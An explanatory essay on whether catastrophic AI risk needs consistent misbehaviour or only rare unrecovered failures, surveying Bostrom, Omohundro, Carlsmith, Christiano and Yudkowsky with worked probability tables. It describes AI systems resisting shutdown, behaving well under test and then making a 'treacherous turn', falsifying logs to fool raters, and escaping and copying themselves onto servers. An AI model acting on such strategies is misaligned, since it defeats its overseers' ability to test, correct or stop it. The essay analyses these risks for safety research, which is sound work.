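# Does catastrophe from goal-directed AI require consistent misbehaviour, or only rare failures that are never recovered from?

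## The paperclip maximiser and the question it raises

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment in which a very capable AI, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, destroys humanity because people and everything they depend on are made of matter it could turn into paperclips or paperclip factories. Hardly anyone expects this exact machine to appear. People who worry about AI use the story to argue that a system could do unlimited harm without malice and without breaking down. Some sceptics answer that real AI systems misbehave only now and then, in no particular direction, whereas the imagined machine goes wrong at every step. Whether that answer succeeds depends on what a catastrophe requires. "Catastrophe" here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, and smaller disasters count as accidents or incidents.

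### The story and its versions

The paperclip maximiser first appeared in a mailing-list message by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. The version most people cite is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) is about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and it uses paperclips twice. The first example illustrates that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the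 resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom gives little more detail than this, and later tellers added most of the plot in popular versions, such as the bank accounts, the stolen clips and the weapons.

Nine years later, Bostrom (2012) set out the theory behind the story in *The Superintelligent Will*, which argues for two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence means that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as resources and survival. In a footnote, Bostrom also addressed the seemingly easy solution of asking for fewer paperclips.

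An agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips still can't be completely certain it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or one clip may fall short of the specification. It can test the batch, correct any fault and test again. Bostrom's agent maximises expected utility, so it picks the action with the highest average value over the outcomes it considers possible. If stopping gains nothing and another test gains a little, it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

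An invented example shows that whether an agent ever stops testing can depend on whether testing has any downside for it. Suppose the chance of an undetected fault is one in a million, and each test finds and repairs half of the remaining faults. The first test adds 0.0000005 to the probability of success, and each later test adds half as much as the one before, so the gain never reaches zero. If testing has no downside, the agent has no reason to stop. But if each test lowers the agent's utility by even a billionth of the value of success, it stops after the ninth, because the tenth would gain slightly less than it loses. Bostrom himself says that the endless testing happens only if it has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action has higher expected utility.

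He used the idea again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), this time with a fixed target of one million paperclips. In the retelling in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the AI makes exactly one million, can never rule out a mistake in its count, and ends by converting the solar system into equipment for counting more accurately. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives the target as ten, but the size of the number makes no difference to the argument.

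*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a discussion of the 32-paperclip footnote, proposes that the program halt once its confidence passes some threshold. The program need not also be certain that it has passed the threshold, so it avoids an endless series of checks on its own checks. One commenter replied that this works for a program that cannot alter itself, but that a self-improving AI would probably drop the rule because it interferes with maximising. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons and easily fulfilled goals as further ways to make committing huge resources less attractive. The fixed-target version therefore seems weaker than its fame suggests. It shows that a modest target is not enough by itself to make a maximiser modest, but not that every modest request ends in ruin.

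All the versions share the same kind of agent. Arbital's wiki page *Paperclip maximizer* precisely defines this agent as one that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent need not be able to think of every possible action, but among those it has evaluated, it must always prefer the one it expects to yield the most paperclips.

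The trouble over consistency begins with that "always". As AI Frontiers stresses, the harm in the scenario comes from a machine doing one thing extremely well, not from a malfunction. The same essay also makes the sceptical case that it is hard to picture a language model counting and recounting a user's paperclips until it has consumed the world.

### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

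In many retellings, somebody asks for paperclips but forgets to say how many, and the AI, like a genie, follows the request literally. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives a typical version. It blames a machine without common sense and summarises the sequence as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race."

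On this reading, the remedy is either to phrase requests more carefully or to build machines that understand what people mean. Language models handle vague instructions well, so the second remedy seems to exist already, and the scenario can seem obsolete.

The argument, however, concerns what the system ends up pursuing, whether or not it understands what its makers meant. *Superintelligence 12* explains that a clever AI will know what its makers intended, but that this knowledge gives it no reason to change the goal it has. Similarly, a tax lawyer can understand what the legislature was trying to achieve and still look for a loophole.

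An AI system could come to pursue the wrong goal in two ways. In outer misalignment, people specify a goal that differs from what they want. In inner misalignment, they specify a reasonable goal, but training produces a system that pursues a different one. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the paperclip maximiser as a case of inner misalignment, in which nobody asked for paperclips and the AI's internal processes arrived at a goal that looks arbitrary from outside. The paperclips stand in for any such goal. A note on Arbital adds that the goal need not be silly or even describable, only some distance from what humans prefer.

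The genie reading has some basis in Bostrom's own work. His book discusses "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the letter of its goal in a way that its programmers never meant. For example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. In a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the programmers then forbid interference with the muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The wording matters in these cases, but the AI does not misunderstand it. The repairs fail because the AI is still searching for the easiest way to satisfy a criterion.

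Comprehension is not worthless either. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, which would help a great deal if its goal were already to serve that intention. AI Frontiers go further and argue that systems trained to imitate human text pick up roughly human goals along with human language. This is a claim about what the system pursues, so it meets the argument where the observation that chatbots understand us does not. (The same essay warns that newer reasoning models, whose training rewards correct answers rather than imitation, may drift away from human-like goals.)

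### What "consistent misbehaviour" runs together

To ask how consistently an AI must fail, we first need some idea of what counts as a failure. "Doing something its designers did not intend" is too broad, because unintended behaviour can be useful or harmless. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* gives the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, and its designers can hardly have intended it, but it was a superb move and they wanted a program that wins at Go. In another of the paper's examples, AI agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world learned to ride on top of crates by exploiting the way the simulator handled movement, which nobody had planned but which did no harm.

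Harm is a more useful test. A failure is behaviour that causes harm unwanted by the people responsible for the system, or that would cause such harm if nobody stepped in. Recovery means that someone or something stops or undoes the harm before it becomes permanent; noticing it is not enough.

"Consistent misbehaviour" combines three separate questions. The first is how often the system fails, as a share of its opportunities, the occasions on which it could do serious harm. The second is whether its failures tend in the same direction. A clerk whose mistakes favour the customer one day and the shop the next may leave the accounts roughly balanced after a year, while a clerk who makes as many mistakes, all in his own favour, leaves the shop short of money. The third is whether the failures can be undone. A wrong figure in a ledger can be corrected at the audit, but if the only copy of the ledger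 is burned, the records are lost. The paperclip maximiser is the worst case on all three, so it can give the impression that they always occur together.

Frequency and recovery, at least, clearly do not:

| | Recovered | Unrecovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | A coding assistant deletes a database once in thousands of sessions, and engineers restore it from a backup. | A driver-assistance system fails to brake once in millions of miles, and a pedestrian dies. |
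| **Frequent** | A spam filter blocks genuine messages every day, and users fetch them from the junk folder. | The paperclip maximiser: every action serves the wrong goal, and nobody can stop it. |

The braking case shows that rare, unrecovered failures are ordinary at a small scale. A death is permanent, but a single death is not a catastrophe in the sense defined above. The dispute is over whether a rare failure could permanently harm humanity as a whole.

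"Consistency" can mean two things. Consistency across runs is how far a system does the same thing when someone repeats the same task. Consistency within a run is how far its actions in one attempt serve a single aim. A chess player who opens differently in every game but aims every move at checkmate has little consistency across runs but much within each one. A sleepwalker who opens the same three cupboards every night for no purpose is consistent across runs but not within them. The paperclip maximiser has both kinds. An AI that carried out a long harmful plan would need consistency within that run, but it is much less obvious that it would have to attempt the same plan in every other run.

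Rare failures also come in more than one kind. A random slip could happen at any opportunity and serves no aim, like a clerk's occasional typing error. Triggered misbehaviour reliably occurs under certain conditions, as when a clerk steals whenever he is alone with the safe. It looks rare only because those conditions are rare.

The two clerks can have the same failure rate. Suppose that one mistypes a single entry in 1,000, and that the other is alone with the safe on one evening in 1,000 and steals on that evening. Each has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. This is a fair forecast of the typist's next month, but the thief's rate mostly reflects how often he is left alone, and it will rise to 100 per cent if the manager puts him on solo night duty. Worse, a manager who has only watched him when other people were around will have recorded no thefts.

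A payroll program that miscalculates every 29 February has a trigger for failure but no goal. A goal can also supply a trigger, as in a case Bostrom described in 2012. An agent that cares only about calculating the digits of pi may cooperate with people because that is the best way to get more digits. If its situation changes so that it expects more digits from destroying the human species, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal has stayed the same. An observer who judged the agent only by how often it misbehaved would have called it safe until then, because it had never misbehaved.

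### The question in exact form

A goal-directed AI chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome, and changes its actions when they do not. To cause a catastrophe, must such an AI misbehave at most opportunities, and in the same direction each time? Or is it enough for it to fail once, if nobody halts or undoes the harm before it becomes permanent?

There are four main positions.

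- The standard argument is that a sufficiently capable AI with a wrong final goal will pursue that goal steadily, and will seek resources and resist correction because these serve almost any goal.
- Others reply to the sceptics that steadiness is unnecessary, since even a small chance of failure adds up over many opportunities and one unrecovered failure is enough.
- A third group expects AI systems to fail inconsistently, so that the disasters to prepare for resemble industrial accidents more than the patient pursuit of an alien goal.
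- The last group rejects the scenario's premises or its framing, and doubts that real systems have fixed final goals of this kind, or that a story about one all-powerful machine is a good guide to what could go wrong.

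## The standard argument: steady pursuit of a wrong goal

The standard argument has four premises: a highly capable AI could have a final goal that is bad for people; that goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop anyone from interfering; it would be capable enough to overcome human resistance; and the result would be a catastrophe. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise readers to treat such arguments as aiming for plausibility, not proof.

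### The four premises

The first premise rests on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any end. A common objection is that a truly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are pointless, but Bostrom thinks it could see this and still not be motivated by it. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever else it needs to understand them fully. He allows small exceptions, since a very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

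The thesis removes an objection, but it gives no reason to expect a bad goal. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible and does not make any particular goal easy to install. That reason has to come from how people build AI. Bales and colleagues describe a program that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. Another system, which had to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, learned to pick up shields and kept doing so in worlds without monsters. Both cases show that training can instil something its designers did not want, though neither shows an aim that extends beyond the game.

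The classic example of the second premise, instrumental convergence, is a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The printed version (Omohundro, 2008) opens with the claim that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on, as *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) points out. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013), another text on his website, adds that the robot could use money for chess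 books and tutors.

Bostrom generalised the point but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to fill in a tax return, for example, but no drive to do it. His list of widely useful aims has five entries: survival, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Keeping the same goal is the least obvious. An agent that expects its goal to change also expects to stop working towards its current goal, so the change is a loss by the standard of that goal. Bostrom attaches conditions to the list. An agent might alter its own goal to make a promise credible, for instance, and one that arrives after its rivals have taken the available resources may have no chance to expand. Some philosophers dispute particular entries altogether. The thesis is also only about reasons an agent has, and other reasons can outweigh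 them.

The third premise is that the AI could win. Bales and colleagues give three ways this might happen. The system might be far better than people at tasks that bring power, such as making money on the stock market or developing weapons. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of cooperating systems might win by outnumbering people. Or people might hand over power, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

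The fourth premise, that all this ends in catastrophe, depends on conflict between the AI and people. An AI might disempower people to stop them interfering, or take the resources they live on. Carlsmith (2021), in the Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI would actively work against anyone who tried to contain it. The standard argument therefore explains why people would not recover from a failure, because the goal that causes the harm also gives the AI a reason to defeat attempts to stop it.

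### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer assumptions about the machine. His version sets a date, 2070, by which the following would happen:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (hacking, research and persuasion, for example), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them.
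2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they meet in use than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
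5. This power-seeking grows, in total, until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. He describes his estimates as rough and unstable.

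Carlsmith's version of the argument replaces the maximiser with a planner, which uses a model of the world to pick actions that lead to outcomes it rates highly, or does something close enough for that description to predict its behaviour. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances, and it need not plan all the time or be able to rewrite itself. The argument also doesn't require a single AI to dominate the world, because the fifth premise is about the combined power-seeking of many systems.

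The words "any" in the third premise and "some" in the fourth matter most to the dispute over consistency. A system that seeks power on even one input fails the third premise's standard, however well it behaves on all the others. The argument includes nothing like the paperclip maximiser's rule of always preferring the action with the most expected clips.

Carlsmith keeps a link between bad objectives and power. If a system is pursuing a problematic objective, power would help it, and it is in a position to see this, he expects it to seek power by default. He thinks this step is one of the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead. In one of his examples, an AI runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when it should also supply town B. This is harmful, but the AI is not trying to gain power or to keep anyone from correcting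 it. It could plan cleverly for town A without considering any plan that involves more power for itself. Carlsmith grants that training might produce such systems, because developers will penalise any power-seeking they can see. He doubts that this would be easy, since the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was able to notice.

He also answers the objection that most people are intelligent planners and do not try to take over the world. For most of them, the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether a planner seeks power depends on its goal, but also on what the attempt would demand and how likely it is to succeed.

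### Two decisions in numbers

Suppose people are about to shut down a paperclip maximiser. If it accepts, there will be one million paperclips. If it resists and succeeds, there will be one billion, and if it resists and fails, there will be none. Resisting produces more paperclips on average whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000, so the maximiser will resist at any chance above that. With a 1 in 500 chance, resisting produces two million on average, so it would resist even though it would almost certainly end up with none.

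Changing what the agent values changes the result:

| What the agent values | Value of accepting | Value of resisting | It resists when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clip equally | 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000,000 | p is above 1 in 1,000 |
| Clips up to two million | 1,000,000 | p × 2,000,000 | p is above 1 in 2 |
| Clips up to one million | 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 | never |
| The square root of the number of clips (aversion to risk) | 1,000 | p × 31,623 | p is above about 1 in 32 |
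| Every clip equally, less 500 million for the side effects of resisting | 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000,000 − 500,000,000 | p is above 501 in 1,000 |

The agent that wants only a million clips has nothing to gain by resisting shutdown, but only because its clips would be safe afterwards. If it thought there was a 1 per cent chance that people would then melt them down, it would resist whenever its chance of success was above 99 per cent.

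The square-root agent values each extra clip less than the one before, much as an extra pound matters less to a rich person, so it needs much better odds before it will gamble. This caution protects people only while resisting them is riskier for the agent than not resisting.

A penalty for side effects must grow with what the agent stands to gain. If success would bring a trillion clips and the penalty stayed at 500 million, the threshold would fall from 501 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. Designers would also have to get the agent to care about the penalty. Carlsmith points out that penalties on high-impact actions have the same problems as other objectives, since the measure may miss what people care about and training may instil something else.

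In the second decision, an agent whose goal is to have exactly one million paperclips chooses whether to count them again. Like Bostrom's agent with its 32 clips, it keeps recounting as long as recounting has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

Of the three changes, only a penalty for each recount stops this agent by itself. The agent stops once another count would gain it less than the penalty. A cap on clips does nothing because the agent's goal is already bounded, so the agent would also have to be content with less than complete certainty. Risk aversion does not help either. There are only two outcomes, the right number and the wrong one, and the agent prefers a better chance of the right one however it weighs them.

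But that loss has to count in the agent's own goal. If the agent takes a city's electricity to run its counting machines, the city bears the loss, and an agent whose goal includes only its total loses nothing. The cap that made the first agent accept shutdown does not stop the second from counting, so designers cannot assume that a remedy for one kind of excess will fix another.

In a later essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. Showing that power would be useful to an AI does not show that the AI would try to seize it. That depends on how satisfied it is with its best cooperative option, how much it values the power on offer, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes trying and failing. His example is an employee who could hack her company's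 payment system, with an even chance of ending up with about $10 million and a life on the run. The money would be useful to her, but she may well not try if she likes her job, hates lying or dreads arrest.

The classic form of the argument seems to need none of this detail because, as Carlsmith explains, it assumes an AI that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such an AI is unlikely to fail, and it can choose a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Similarly, if p in the table rises to 999 in 1,000, every agent resists except the one that wants only a million clips. For a weaker AI, the conclusion depends on its options and motives together. The standard argument therefore depends more on capability, its third premise, than the fame of instrumental convergence would suggest.

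### The treacherous turn

The same arithmetic explains how an AI with a wrong goal could behave well for years. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the point when such an AI switches from cooperating to openly pursuing its own goal, once it expects to succeed.

The argument starts with an AI system that has a goal its makers did not intend. The system understands that people are testing it and will retrain or scrap it if they dislike what they see. Suppose that obeying would yield a million paperclips, and that open defiance would yield a billion but succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. Defiance would then yield 100,000 paperclips on average, less than obedience, so the system obeys. It also has a reason to pass its tests, because passing leads to deployment, which gives it more influence. On the tests, it may look the same as a system with the goal its makers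 wanted. Later it gains new skills or wider access to computers, or more people come to depend on it, and its chance of success rises to 1 in 100. Defiance would now yield ten million paperclips on average, ten times as many as obedience, although the system's goal has not changed.

Even then it might wait. Suppose it expects its chance of success to reach 50% next year, but also sees a 90% chance that its makers will replace it first, leaving it with no clips. Waiting would still yield 50 million clips on average, five times as many as acting now. There would be very little for people to notice before such a patient agent acted.

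In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2023) argues that training could produce this pattern without anyone planning it. He describes increasingly serious ways an AI could earn good ratings dishonestly. It might flatter its raters, write code that fools their tests, falsify logs, or take over a server to hide its errors. In the most extreme case, AI systems together disempower humanity, leaving nobody who could lower their ratings. When people catch an AI in a lesser form of cheating, they give it a low rating. That could teach it not to cheat, or to cheat only when nobody will find out. Both lessons avoid the low rating, and Christiano does not know which one training would favour.

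If an AI learns the second lesson, a half-measure that people are likely to detect is a mistake. Christiano therefore thinks it fairly likely that people would not see AI systems move gradually from small tricks to large ones. Some small failures would come early and then stop, either because the AI had become honest or because it had learned what people could detect.

Something similar has already happened in a much simpler system. Carlsmith relays an account of an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated while he studied their evolution. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomised the inputs to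 make the test harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them escaped deletion. They had no plan and no understanding of the experiment. Selection on test results was enough to produce organisms that passed the test and still replicated faster outside it. The experiment is good evidence that good test results can mislead, but it is no evidence that an AI would form a long-term plan to deceive.

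The standard argument therefore predicts that the AI will behave well on nearly every occasion, because it misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. The observation that AI systems seldom misbehave is consistent with this argument. If the AI first misbehaves on the first occasion when misbehaviour could cause a catastrophe (the "first critical try"), nobody will be able to learn from it afterwards.

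A system with a good goal would also behave well for years, so such a record is not evidence for the argument either. The argument's defenders need other evidence, and Christiano said that if the problems are real, clear experimental evidence will probably come in advance. Researchers should sometimes catch a system that is clever enough to cheat but not clever enough to hide it. If they looked hard for such cases and found none, that would be evidence against the argument, whereas ordinary good behaviour is not.

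### The consistency the argument needs

The standard argument requires an AI to pursue a wrong goal steadily enough that the goal determines what it does at the decisive moment. It does not require frequent, visible misbehaviour. According to Carlsmith, the AI's behaviour on that occasion must come from a plan. Being able to plan is not enough, because a language model might be capable of planning and still produce its output in some other way. The AI's search for plans must also include one that involves seizing power, and the AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead for that power to be useful. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes gains nothing from computing power that would take an hour to steal.

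The AI must then keep to the plan, which Carlsmith calls "adequate execution coherence". This is consistency within a run, and longer plans require more of it. Suppose the system has a 1 per cent chance of dropping the plan at each step. It would complete a 10-step plan about 90 per cent of the time, a 100-step plan about 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts.

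These figures treat every lapse as final, which is too strict. People finish long projects despite distractions and bad days because they return to the work. An AI could likewise behave erratically from step to step and still reach its goal, provided something kept returning it to that goal and its lapses didn't expose what it was doing. The argument therefore allows for a good deal of random error, as long as the goal persists through it.

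Whether it also needs consistency across runs depends on how many systems a takeover would require. If one copy of one model could do it alone, the other copies could all behave well. But in the scenario Christiano considers most likely, AI systems already run factories, data centres and most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and many of them fail together. That would require many systems to make the same decision at about the same time. Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are more likely than unrelated systems to share a long-term goal, but even copies might each seek power for themselves. And if they turned against people on different days, those still cooperating could help people stop the rest.

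## The reply: rare failures are enough if nothing undoes them

The standard argument assumes that an AI keeps a goal long enough to carry out a plan. The reply to the sceptics is meant to work without that assumption. AI systems act so many times that even very rare failures will happen, and one is enough to cause a catastrophe if nobody can undo the harm.

### The arithmetic

Suppose AI systems face N opportunities to do serious harm. On each one, a system fails with probability p, and people then halt or undo the harm with probability r. An opportunity ends in an unrecovered failure only if the system fails and the recovery fails too, which has probability p(1 − r). It therefore passes safely with probability 1 − p(1 − r). If the opportunities are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all N pass safely is this number raised to the power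 N. The chance of at least one unrecovered failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p(1 − r))^N

With a billion opportunities to fail (N = 10^9) and a failure rate of one in a million (p = 10^-6), there will be 1,000 failures on average. The outcome depends on how many of those failures people recover from.

| Chance of recovery (r) | Unrecovered failures expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
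| 0.99 | 10 | above 99.9 per cent |
| 0.999 | 1 | about 63 per cent |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | about 10 per cent |
| 0.99999 | 0.01 | about 1 per cent |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates. Nobody knows p or r for AI failures that could cause a catastrophe.

The AI fails once in a million opportunities in all four rows, but the chance of loss ranges from remote to near certain. So a low failure rate does not by itself show that a system is safe. In the formula, making failures ten times rarer has the same effect as making failed recoveries ten times rarer, and a tenfold increase in use cancels either gain. With r at 0.99999, going from one billion opportunities to ten billion raises the chance of loss from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

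### Copies that fail together

AI failures are probably not independent, because companies run many copies of a single model, and the copies have the same flaws. An input that makes one copy fail may make all of them fail.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI each run one site in a country's power grid. Each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and repair crews can handle 20 sites at once. If the copies fail independently, at least one site goes down on about 63 per cent of days, but the crews practically never face more than 20. If the copies always fail together, no sites go down on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day all 1,000 do and the crews cannot cope. Both cases average one failure a day, but correlation makes outages much less frequent, much larger and harder to reverse.

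Whether that is worse overall depends on how much harder recovery becomes. In the earlier example, with a billion opportunities and r at 0.99999, copies failing in groups of 1,000 would leave a million independent opportunities. If recovery stayed as reliable as before, the risk would fall to a thousandth of what it was. If people recovered from only 99 per cent of these joint failures, the chance of an unrecovered one would be back at 1 per cent. If they recovered from only half, it would be about 39 per cent.

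Joint failure also matters when AI systems have aims of their own. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, distinguishes four situations in which AI agents could disempower nearly all humans:

- A single agent could do it alone.
- A group of agents could do it by coordinating, and they are able to coordinate.
- Agents that do not coordinate would do it if they all sought power within a short period.
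- Agents that do not coordinate would do it even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

Copies count as one agent here, roughly, if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. The last two situations don't require a shared plan. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from an AI laboratory and begins copying itself onto servers in one country. Another later does the same in a second country, perhaps without knowing about the first. People may regain full control between the escapes if they are six months apart, but may not if they are only a few days apart.

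Carlsmith thinks it highly unlikely that many agents would seek power at the same moment by coincidence, but they could respond to the same event. A war or a natural disaster might give many of them a better chance of seizing power at once. One agent's open attempt might also prompt others to join in, because it has weakened the defenders or because they hope to share the gains.

Carlsmith also quotes Christiano's description of a "correlated automation failure" from which people could not recover. In this scenario, a few automated systems go wrong after a local shock and make it worse. This pushes more systems outside the conditions they were trained for, so they fail too, and frightened people add mistakes of their own. Some of the systems are seeking influence and stop cooperating because the crisis has changed their incentives, but others just break.

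Blocking secret communication between AI agents might prevent them from coordinating, but they could still react to the same war or blackout. Carlsmith therefore considers correlated power-seeking over a short period harder to rule out than a coordinated takeover.

### Failures that fall where recovery is unlikely

The formula uses the same p and r for every opportunity. If these are only averages, the result can be badly wrong.

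Suppose an AI has a million opportunities to misbehave, and people can undo the harm on all but one. If it fails at random at a rate of one in a million, it will fail about once, almost certainly where the harm can be undone, and the expected number of unrecovered failures is one in a million. Now suppose a second AI has the same average failure rate, but misbehaves only in response to a trigger that is present only on the unrecoverable opportunity. It also fails once, but the loss is certain, so the expected number of unrecovered failures is 1. Putting the average failure rate into the formula gives one in a million for both AIs, which is right for the first but a million times too low for the second.

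The general expression for the expected number of unrecovered failures has an extra term:

N × [average p × (1 − average r) + covariance of p and (1 − r)]

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is zero for random slips, because they are equally likely whether or not recovery is possible. In the triggered case, it accounts for almost all of the result.

The effect is large even when the trigger is unreliable. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing on the one opportunity where failure can't be undone, and never fails anywhere else. Its average failure rate is one in 100 million, a hundred times lower than that of the AI with random slips, but its expected number of unrecovered failures is 10,000 times higher.

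An AI waiting to make a treacherous turn would be an extreme case, because it would deliberately choose a moment when recovery was impossible. But failures can also cluster at such moments without a goal behind them. For example, a flood might confuse the AI that controls a dam and also cut the phone lines that the engineers need to take over from it.

Clustering can also make people safer. When engineers put their best checks where harm would be permanent, they lower p there, and the covariance becomes negative. If the AI never fails on the one opportunity where failure would be unrecoverable, the expected number of unrecovered failures is zero, however often it fails elsewhere.

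### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano makes a related distinction in *Low stakes alignment*, which is about getting AI systems to pursue what people want ("alignment"). A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They then need to care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. This definition excludes settings where an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources. In a low-stakes setting, a system may behave badly for a while when it meets new conditions, but people can use what happened to retrain it before it does anything irreversible.

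Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do if the system behaves well afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions it makes before people correct it by retraining. The total damage it can do before that correction is then ρk. The aim is for the system's total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T.

Suppose a bank uses an AI to decide on loans of £1,000 and retrains it after every ten decisions. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit on the total loss is £1 million after 10,000 loans and £10 million after a million loans. The average loss falls from £100 a loan to £10 because √T grows more slowly than T. But if the same AI can also move the bank's entire capital of £1 billion with a single instruction, ρk rises to £10 billion. That is more than the bank has, so the limit doesn't rule out the AI making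 good decisions for years and then ruining the bank with one instruction.

Mathematicians can prove such a limit for a class of well-behaved learning problems. Neural networks fall outside that class, so Christiano relies on rougher arguments for them. He splits alignment into the low-stakes problem and "handling catastrophes". He works on the first because he can define it more precisely, and does not claim that the real world is low-stakes. The reply about rare failures concerns the second problem, where retraining comes too late to help and people have to prevent the failure in advance.

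Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation could still deteriorate piece by piece, because they would have time to undo the damage but might not recognise it.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the danger comes from a single high-stakes occasion. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. One of his examples is an AI that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He accepts that people can first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but they cannot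 learn from an error that kills them. He does not call the problem impossible for human science given 100 years and unlimited retries.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, calls the same difficulty a gap between "before" and "after". Adler explains in a review of the book that the AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. Afterwards it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. People can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it.

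Carlsmith finds the phrase "first critical try" slippery. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try in one sense, since anyone who wrongly assumes it isn't poisoned won't get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. The same goes for a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano, if all the evidence suggests that it can't set off an eruption. Having only one try is alarming when failure is reasonably likely, and showing that failure is likely requires a separate argument.

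People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising on lower-stakes cases that are similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith therefore separates the claim that there will be a critical try with AI from the further claim that people cannot learn enough from weaker systems to pass it.

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AI systems could take over if they tried. From then on, safety depends on what they choose to do rather than on limits to their abilities. There may be no sharp boundary, because a takeover attempt succeeds only with some probability, and each new system may have better odds than the last. He also thinks people might avoid one kind of critical try altogether by making sure no single AI is ever in a position to take over. Keeping groups of AI systems from reaching that position seems harder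 to him, because people may need some powerful AI systems to guard against others.

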